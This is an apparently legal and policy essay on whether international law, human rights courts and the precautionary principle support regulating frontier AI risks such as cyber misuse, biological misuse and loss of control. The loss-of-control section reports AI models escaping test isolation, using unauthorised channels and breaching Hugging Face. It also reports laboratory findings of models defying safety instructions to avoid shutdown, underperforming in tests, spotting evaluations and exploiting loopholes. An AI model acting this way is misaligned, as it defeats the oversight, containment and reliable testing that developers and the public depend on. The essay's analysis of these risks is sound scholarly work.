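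The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, uses a looser test. Its General Comment 36, on the right to life, requires states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The guidance isn't binding, but governments and courts take it seriously. It endorses the precautionary approach by name, though only in its paragraph on the environment, so Trouwborst's limit applies here too. Another paragraph says that states should not develop autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them would be lawful. So the Committee is willing to address a new technology early, but in this case the threat to life was not in doubt.

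Druzin and colleagues cite the Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia as evidence that a threat can be 10 to 15 years away and still count. The Committee considered sea-level rise over that period but rejected the claim about the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It upheld their claims about their homes and their culture. A government accused of neglecting AI could also argue that it still had time, although that would be less convincing if capabilities kept improving every month.

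The European Court's cases on dangerous activities are more useful to Druzin and colleagues. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. The Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and it expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. But experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier, so the hazard was well understood and only the timing of an explosion was uncertain.

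In Tătar v. Romania (2009), the science was in doubt. Cyanide had escaped from a gold-processing plant near the home of a father and his asthmatic son. The European Court of Human Rights could not establish that the cyanide had worsened the boy's asthma, but it still found a violation because Romania had failed to assess the plant's risks properly and inform the public. The Court cited the precautionary principle. The case is limited as a precedent for AI because it concerned the right to private and family life, and because the spill had already happened.

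A closer parallel, though less helpful to Druzin and colleagues, is a 1997 case in which people living near a Swiss nuclear power station wanted a court to review the renewal of its licence. The European Court ruled against them because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. The case was about access to a court, not the right to life, but it shows how the judges treated a small chance of a catastrophe.

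The Court went further in KlimaSeniorinnen (2024), a climate case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt adequate climate rules, and it left open whether the right to life applied. This matters for AI because the Court required general regulation against a danger that threatens everyone and that no country can remove alone. But the judges relied heavily on the scientific consensus about climate change, and there is no such consensus about loss of control over AI.

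The most persuasive reason for extending the right to life to frontier AI risks is that courts are supposed to make rights effective in practice. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of General Comment 36, said that waiting until the last minute would be like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to bring a complaint. A court might well accept this argument for a danger backed by solid evidence, but accepting it for a danger whose existence experts dispute would be a large step.

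If a court took that step, the duty would probably be looser than "regulate AI development" suggests. States choose their own means of protecting life, so judges would mainly check whether a government had studied the danger and adopted some reasonable rules. The right to life also supports some uses of AI. UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life.

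### Harm that crosses a border

States also have a duty, independent of the precautionary principle, not to knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The ICJ applied this duty in the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but in 1949 the court held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them so close to the shore without the Albanians noticing, and Albania had not warned the ships. The court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence lay. Countries worried about a foreign AI laboratory would have much the same difficulty getting evidence.

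Suppose AI agents on servers in one country break into hospital computers in another. The victims' government traces the attack and reports it, but the first government does nothing. This situation is quite like Corfu Channel, and the first government can see that the attack is happening without settling any scientific dispute. It makes little difference whether criminals are directing the agents or the developer has lost control of them.

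States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts listed it in 2015 among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since said the duty is law, while Britain and Israel have doubted that enough state practice supports it.

This duty is hard to apply to the risk of extinction from AI. Albania knew about a particular minefield, but a government that hosts an AI developer may know only that some experts fear what a future model could do, and Corfu Channel doesn't require it to act on a general fear.

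The 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, come closer to supporting Druzin and colleagues' argument. They cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment, and they expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. But they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They would cover the release of an engineered virus, but it is doubtful whether they cover malicious code. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, and the ICJ has separately developed a duty to prevent harm in environmental cases.

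### What the AI treaty and codes require

The first binding treaty on AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Under Article 16, parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and match their measures to the severity and probability of the harm. The convention does not mention precaution and has no counterpart to the Principle 15 rule.

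Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must therefore consider a ban but need not impose one. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and what to do about them. The drafters thought bans suitable only for unacceptable risks. They wanted governments to look first for ways to reduce the risk, and to review any ban so that they could lift it later.

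The convention's scope is a bigger obstacle to using it against frontier risks. It leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. For private companies, a party may apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, particularly those for most private-sector activities, to limit the convention's effectiveness.

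It is also not in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, and Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report from late September, still listed only that one. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot be in force before January 2027. Until it takes effect, signatories such as the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan need only refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose.

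EU law is a good deal stronger. The EU's courts made precaution a general principle of EU law in 2002, and they apply it to health and consumer safety as well as the environment. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice said the EU legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information alleging possible health risks from a relatively new product. That duty is close to the one Druzin and colleagues want, but it binds only the EU and its members.

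The EU has also legislated through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure them against theft. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, the risks that EU officials now oversee include biological weapons, cyber offences and loss of human control. The Act therefore addresses one of the ways Druzin and colleagues fear AI could destroy humanity, although they say it does not directly confront extinction.

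Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the Act mostly does not cover pre-market testing or models used only for internal research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so the Act might not cover an incident like that, even though it is a fairly clear warning about loss of control.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, refers explicitly to precaution. A recital in its safety and security chapter recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. It also says that signatories should consider where the technology is heading when they identify such risks. Recitals explain the commitments that follow but do not add new ones. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in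 2025. Still, it shows that regulators and several leading developers accept precaution as a way of thinking about frontier AI.

### Who could bring a claim?

Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because its courts and committees already exist and hear complaints. This advantage is smaller for AI than for most subjects, because the leading developers are mainly in the United States and China. The United States has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. Neither country is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention.

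People in Europe could take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court rejected the claims of the four women who applied as individuals but let their association sue because of the special features of climate change. An AI safety group would have to persuade the judges to make another exception.

It probably could not sue a foreign government there either. On the same day, the Court dismissed a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because emissions that affect people abroad do not bring those people within a state's jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory, but the European Court has not followed that opinion.

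The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The AI convention, once in force, would leave disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. National courts are often more practical. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government, on human rights grounds, to cut emissions, and a similar case could be brought about AI.

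The General Assembly could also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The request needs only a majority vote, and no state has a veto. An opinion on AI could clarify whether the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment.

### What the law supports today

A court applying current law would probably not find a general duty to regulate frontier AI against extinction. Narrower duties are easier to defend. A state that learns of a serious AI-enabled attack from its territory on another country should do what it reasonably can to stop the attack, although some governments would call that a voluntary norm. European states must have rules for activities that they know can kill people, and these could come to include providing models that give expert-level help with biological weapons. A government's refusal to investigate credible warnings would be hard to defend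 under human rights or environmental case law, but nobody has tested this in court outside environmental law.

International law permits states to act much more clearly than it obliges them to. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Reading precaution as permission has the most legal support, though Druzin and colleagues present it as the weaker reading. A government that wants to license frontier models before anyone has proved them dangerous faces little risk under international law if it treats foreign and domestic developers alike.

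## How much evidence does the rule need, and does frontier AI supply it?

A government that wants to act before there is proof still needs some evidence, but Principle 15 does not specify how much. Courts have had to decide, mostly because companies and exporting countries sue when a government restricts their products. The rulings concern seabed mining, animal feed, pesticides and beef, and only those of the EU courts could apply directly to a law on AI. But they show what evidence judges have accepted as sufficient and what they have rejected.

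### The triggers courts have used

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) set the lowest threshold, "plausible indications" of risk, in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The judges did not define the phrase. Presumably a cloud of sediment drifting further than engineers expected would count, but a worry unsupported by any observation would not. The judges also said that extraction calls for more care than prospecting, and that measures diligent enough one year may fall short later, once scientists know more.

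EU judges have asked for more evidence. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to fatten animals, because officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from livestock to people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. Nobody had proved that the drug's use in feed was making human infections harder to treat, and the EU's own advisory committee saw no immediate danger, but the Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. It held that a government may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. It may act once the available data adequately support the claim that the risk exists, even if nobody has fully demonstrated its existence or size. Officials who reject their advisers' opinion need reasons of comparable scientific quality.

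The EU's highest court restated the test in 2010, when it upheld tight limits on fenarimol, a fungicide that some scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. A company called Gowan had challenged the limits. Officials must identify the possible harm to health and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the studies still leave the existence or size of the risk uncertain, officials may restrict the product, provided that real harm to public health is likely "should the risk materialise". That last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it concerns how bad the outcome would be if the risk materialised, and the probability of that happening can be unknown.

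World trade law has its own version of the rule in Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). It permits provisional import restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided they are based on the pertinent information available. The WTO's judges read "insufficient" narrowly. In 2003 they ruled against Japan, which had restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a disease of fruit trees. Japan could not call the evidence insufficient, because there was plenty of it and it suggested that ripe apples hardly ever spread the disease. The judges said that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and that this differs from scientific uncertainty. In 2008 they added that controversy among scientists does not by itself make the evidence insufficient.

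In paragraph 178 of its asbestos ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely on a respected minority of scientists. It had already allowed this in paragraph 194 of its hormones ruling, where it thought such reliance especially fitting if the risk threatens life. But the hormones ruling also contains a limit that matters for AI. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that about one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating beef from hormone-treated cattle. The judges found his estimate insufficient to outweigh the other studies, partly because he had not done research on hormone residues in meat. They wanted the estimate to be supported by a study of that particular danger.

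| Source | What it does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ITLOS, Seabed Disputes Chamber, 2011 | Obliges a state not to disregard a risk | Plausible indications, even if the science is insufficient |
| *Pfizer*, EU, 2002 | Permits a restriction | Adequate support in the data available at the time; a purely hypothetical risk is not enough |
| *Gowan*, EU, 2010 | Permits a restriction | A full assessment that remains inconclusive, and real harm likely if the risk materialises |
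| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | Permits a provisional restriction | Too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, but some pertinent information |
| *Hormones*, 1998, and *Asbestos*, 2001, WTO | Permit reliance on minority science | Qualified and respected sources, with research on the particular risk |

The European Commission's 2000 Communication set out much the same ideas as steps for officials. They identify the potentially dangerous effects, then obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, recording how uncertain it is at each stage. Politicians then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may choose to do nothing. If they act, the measure must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, treat like cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. They must also weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the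 science changes, and be able to decide who has to produce the missing evidence.

None of these legal tests sets a probability threshold. Judges have asked whether there are data, whether someone competent has assessed them, and how grave the harm would be. That suits frontier AI, for which there is no agreed probability of harm. But it means the evidence needs sorting, because people who argue about AI risk often mix up what has happened in the world, what has happened only in testing, and what they expect to happen.

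### Cyber misuse

Attackers already use frontier models. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. The July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also treats such use as documented. The company analyses are good evidence that the attacks occur but poor evidence of how common they are, because each company sees only its own users and chooses what to publish.

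The evidence of what models can do is stronger still, and much of it comes from real software. In the spring of 2026, developers gave a limited group of organisations access to models that were unusually good at finding security flaws. According to the UN panel, within weeks the models had found many previously unknown flaws across major operating systems and web browsers. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in real code, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. Defenders found the previously unknown flaws, but an attacker with the same model could find them too.

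Attacks also need less human steering than they used to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with no criminal directing them. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The extrapolation is to larger attacks, such as one that cut off a region's electricity for weeks or disabled many hospitals at once. Such an attack would plainly be serious, but nobody has yet shown that AI makes one likely. Defenders have the same tools, and the UN panel thinks the balance between attackers and defenders will depend partly on how quickly critical infrastructure operators adopt them. Most cyber damage can also be repaired, though patients may die while a hospital's computers are down.

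### Biological misuse

The UN panel describes no biological attack carried out with a model's help, and it lists malicious use of biology among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It accepts that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered biological agents. But it says the actual extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. The panel's mandate excludes military matters, so its assessment does not cover state weapons programmes.

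The existing evidence comes from tests that are hard to interpret. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. That is weaker than showing that the models would help. A model may have done alarmingly well, or the test may have been too crude to tell. Researchers can't settle the matter by giving a novice a model and a laboratory and seeing whether they produce a dangerous pathogen. Instead, they use substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and have to guess how much of the difficulty these leave out. Even with a model's help, a novice would also need materials, equipment, practical skill, time and the intent to kill a great many people.

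Two links in the chain need no extrapolation, though. Some pathogens can kill millions, and some people have wanted to use them. The uncertainty is almost entirely about how much a model adds to what a determined amateur could already do. That makes the problem narrower than the phrase "biological risk from AI" suggests, and it makes the evidence reasonably comparable to the inconclusive studies in *Gowan*.

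### Loss of control

Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the evidence for loss of control came from laboratories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that also affected systems outside the test environment. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent before it knew which model was behind it. OpenAI later brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI,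 2026).

How much this proves is debatable. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for a hacking evaluation. Breaking into the wrong computers during such a test falls far short of resisting human control in general, and people did regain control. But the isolation that failed was meant for exactly this situation, it failed at one of the leading developers, and the damage reached an outside company. The incident is weak evidence that models have any particular goals, but strong evidence that a developer can lose track of what its models are doing, which is the part of the danger that sceptics used to call easy to manage.

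Test results support the same conclusion, with similar reservations. According to the UN panel, AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel also warns that models could hide dangerous abilities by underperforming in tests, either on human instruction or by their own choice. Overseers can look for hidden behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The panel calls this method promising, but says the reasoning must be faithful and people must be able to follow it. These limits on detection matter because many reassurances about loss of control assume that somebody would notice the problem.

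Testing is also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a clean result means little. Alarming results are also limited as evidence, because researchers often design artificial situations to provoke the behaviour they are looking for. More study reduces uncertainty about most products, but each generation of frontier AI models may make the same study less informative, which matters when deciding whether to wait for better evidence.

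Nobody has observed the steps that would have to follow. AI systems would have to act persistently against their operators' wishes, avoid or survive detection, acquire enough resources that people could not shut them down, and then do something disastrous. The UN panel gives a reason to expect faster progress towards this. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up the arrival of systems that are harder to control. That forecast is reasoned, but Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for an irreversible loss of control. The UN panel warns that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk, but it does not claim that any present system could cause such a loss.

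People often make the case for precaution in a form that courts would reject. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said at the launch of its report that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The warning is reasonable, but a legal rule triggered by the lack of a guarantee would apply to almost anything. The Appellate Body noted in the hormones case that science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will not someday do harm, and it refused to treat this theoretical uncertainty as a risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* has the same problem. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of an existential threat regard the risk as unclear and therefore impossible to discount, which is not enough under *Pfizer*. The violated instructions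 and the failed isolation are better arguments for precaution than the lack of a guarantee.

### What experts say when asked for a number

Since nobody has observed the later steps, many people turn to expert opinion. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered that version. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large figures. Across versions of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers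 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

Wording changes the answers greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers in the same survey dated "full automation of labor" more than 69 years later than the arrival of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The two ideas are quite similar. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, acknowledges this effect in its *FAQ* and says it is why the survey includes several wordings. The group also looked up details of many people who had not replied, to check whether the respondents were typical.

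The choice of respondents matters as much. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at a Harvard debate on the subject answered an adapted version of the extinction question, and their mean estimate before anyone had spoken was 50.5 per cent. People who attend such a debate are presumably more worried than average. Individual researchers differ even more. In *Will AI kill us all*, Klainerman (2026) collects recent statements by current and former staff of leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that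 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, confidently put the risk at zero. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes, such figures cover different periods and different meanings of "doom", so they cannot simply be averaged.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful method. It was a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the estimates for 18 of the 24 were above 10 per cent, including 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for a category combining weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to 12 per cent, and the estimate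 for AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that people did not intend, fell by 8 points to 9 per cent.

These results need some care. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more financial damage than that in 2005. The study therefore says little about extinction, and the combined category cannot show whether the experts were more worried about computer viruses or real ones. The numbers also look high when put together. Even with safeguards, every one of the 24 risks kept at least a 5 per cent chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within about five years would be

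1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not assess the joint probability, so the experts' answers actually imply a lower figure. But the exercise suggests that many respondents were reluctant to give a very small number. Forecasting tournaments, which used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, produced probability estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

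For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academic researchers. The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. The other group expects advanced AI to behave like an agent that develops drives for self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement, academics rated the claim about switching systems off 2.93 on average, while AI safety researchers rated it 1.29.

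Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. About 63 per cent of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that researchers should explain such concepts better. That may be right, but the correlation could be explained equally well by people who already find the danger plausible choosing to read about it. The worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. The sample is small, only about one in ten people replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme, so their average reflects perhaps ten people.

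The two camps overlap considerably. In Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so many experts evidently think the danger is exaggerated but still worth working on. The survey came out well before the Hugging Face incident, which could move some people from one camp to the other because it bears directly on whether people can keep AI contained.

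The deeper objection is that these numbers are not probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits. There are no past cases of extinction through AI to count, and no accepted theory to calculate from. The estimates therefore rest on experts' impressions, and the decimal point in "16.2 per cent" makes the figure look better supported than it is.

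Defenders of the figures can reply that a probability may also express how strongly someone believes something, as when a surgeon estimates the odds of an operation that nobody has tried before. And a minister who refuses to use any number will still act as though the danger were large or small. This reply justifies the figures as reports of opinion. But people normally learn whose beliefs to trust by checking earlier predictions, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Saeri and colleagues themselves describe their percentages as expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

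A forecast of expert opinion can also be mistaken for a probability. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum discussion of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example. The Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Institute's report at first presented as the chance of rapid progress. The Institute changed the wording after a reader objected that nobody had been asked for that chance.

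The unreliability of these estimates matters more for some safeguards than for others. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the probability of disaster is above 1 per cent. Then the decision is the same whether the true figure is nearer the median of 5 per cent or the mean of 16. It could change if the figure were 0.01 per cent, which a survey of impressions can't exclude. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that attention to speculative scenarios distracts from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination. That may be a reason to set priorities differently, but it isn't evidence that the speculative danger is small.

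The surveys do establish that serious concern is common among qualified people. This is useful to a government that wants to rely on minority science, but it does not replace the science. Lucier was also a qualified expert who gave a numerical estimate, and the WTO's judges looked for the research behind it.

### Which harms meet which trigger

Cyber misuse easily meets the evidence threshold. A government hardly needs precaution against ordinary attacks, because they have already caused harm and plain prevention will do. Article 5.7 would be the wrong model for them, since there is enough evidence for a normal risk assessment. Precaution matters for a large attack on infrastructure, which has not happened. Models have been shown to find and exploit serious flaws, attackers are known to use models, and power cuts are known to kill people. That looks like adequate support in the sense of *Pfizer*,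 even though nobody knows how likely such an attack is.

Biological misuse meets the plausible-indications test and fits *Gowan* and Article 5.7 best. Researchers have identified a harm that would be terrible if it occurred, and the studies of it are inconclusive. It probably satisfies *Pfizer* as well, because the evidence on virginiamycin was similar. There was evidence for the early links in the causal chain and the final harm was well understood, but the connection between them was unproven. A company could answer that a test that fails to rule out a danger is not evidence of one. That argument is weaker because the developers found the results worrying enough to change their own products.

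Loss of control can mean two things. The first is an episode in which AI agents act against instructions, escape their operators for a time and seriously damage other people's systems. After July 2026 it would be strange to call that hypothetical, and it meets all the triggers in the table, except perhaps the Article 5.7 conditions, which would depend on how much the outside assessors learn. The second is a permanent loss of control that ends in extinction or something close to it. This plausibly meets the Seabed Chamber's test, since researchers have seen the behaviour that would come first. *Pfizer* would be harder to satisfy, because doctors in that case already knew that resistant infections kill, whereas no one has seen the later steps of an AI takeover in any form.

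Supporters of early action can object that this standard is impossible to meet, because nobody could observe the last link in a chain that ends in extinction and then report it to a court. *Gowan* partly supports them because it emphasises what would follow if the risk materialised, and the two international assessments go some way towards the comprehensive evaluation it requires. The ruling on minority science also helps, provided that a government cites the experiments and reasoning of people like Bengio and leaves out their percentages. A court might well defer to a government that had done this work, but no court is likely to force an unwilling government to act on the extinction scenario alone.

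Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on the measure, as the Commission's steps suggest. The Hugging Face incident alone is enough to justify requiring developers to securely isolate their most capable models during testing. A halt to training would have to rest mainly on the unobserved steps, and would need far better evidence than anyone has produced.

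## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

A government that finds the evidence too weak to justify a costly safeguard can wait for more. People who favour waiting usually expect to write better rules later and think the delay will do little harm, and the Principle 15 rule doesn't exclude that reason. Whether they are right depends mainly on whether a clear warning would come before the damage, and on whether acting too early or too late would be harder to undo.

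### The case for evidence first

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024) argues that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard". It warns that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. One of its examples is using the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act and an American executive order both did this, and the paper saw no solid evidence for the thresholds they set.

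They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a would-be poisoner can learn no more from a model than from a library, a rule against the model doesn't make anyone safer.

The signatories did not define "highly committal" or say how much evidence they would require. Presumably the term covers licences and bans but not reporting forms. They still wanted governments to act in the meantime, and asked for more research, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether those conditions will occur could then still agree on how to respond if they do. The signatories expected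 much more powerful and risky models in the near future, so their case for waiting depends heavily on the warning system working.

Five days later, California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models and the companies that supply their computing power to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and complained that nobody had done an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, presumably a study of where their abilities are heading.

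Much of Newsom's message is about which models the bill covered, more than the evidence of danger. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The bill would also have applied strict standards to a large model doing harmless tasks. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

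According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), the governor turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the seventeen signatories, and other experts for the missing analysis. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The wait ended in legislation, as supporters of evidence-first policy would hope. No AI catastrophe happened in the meantime, but that doesn't prove the wait was wise, because an unwise delay can also end without harm.

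It is harder to say when a wait for scientific agreement would end. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants policymakers to rely on rigorous evidence and expert consensus, but finds that no established body tries to build that consensus on AI policy. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, take on the job and learn from the climate panel's methods. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI that does part of this work. But the UN panel's first assessment left loss of control and biological misuse unsettled, and a government that waits for consensus on them has no date by which to expect it.

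### Who gains from the wait

Industries have often asked for more evidence to put off regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased science that cast doubt on the danger, and told the press that nobody yet knew enough to act. To show how little the language has changed, Casper and colleagues print three unsigned quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

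Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 statement for not disclosing its signatories' ties to companies that AI rules might affect. By their count, five of the seventeen had such ties, including to Meta and several start-ups. The signatories later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what they were.

Readers should have been able to see those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The companies that opposed SB 1047 did not depend on that argument. Michigan Public (2024) reported that OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups for Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, arguing that it would slow AI development and hurt young companies. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, responded to the veto in a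 California State Senate press release. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence and complained that developers still faced no binding restrictions.

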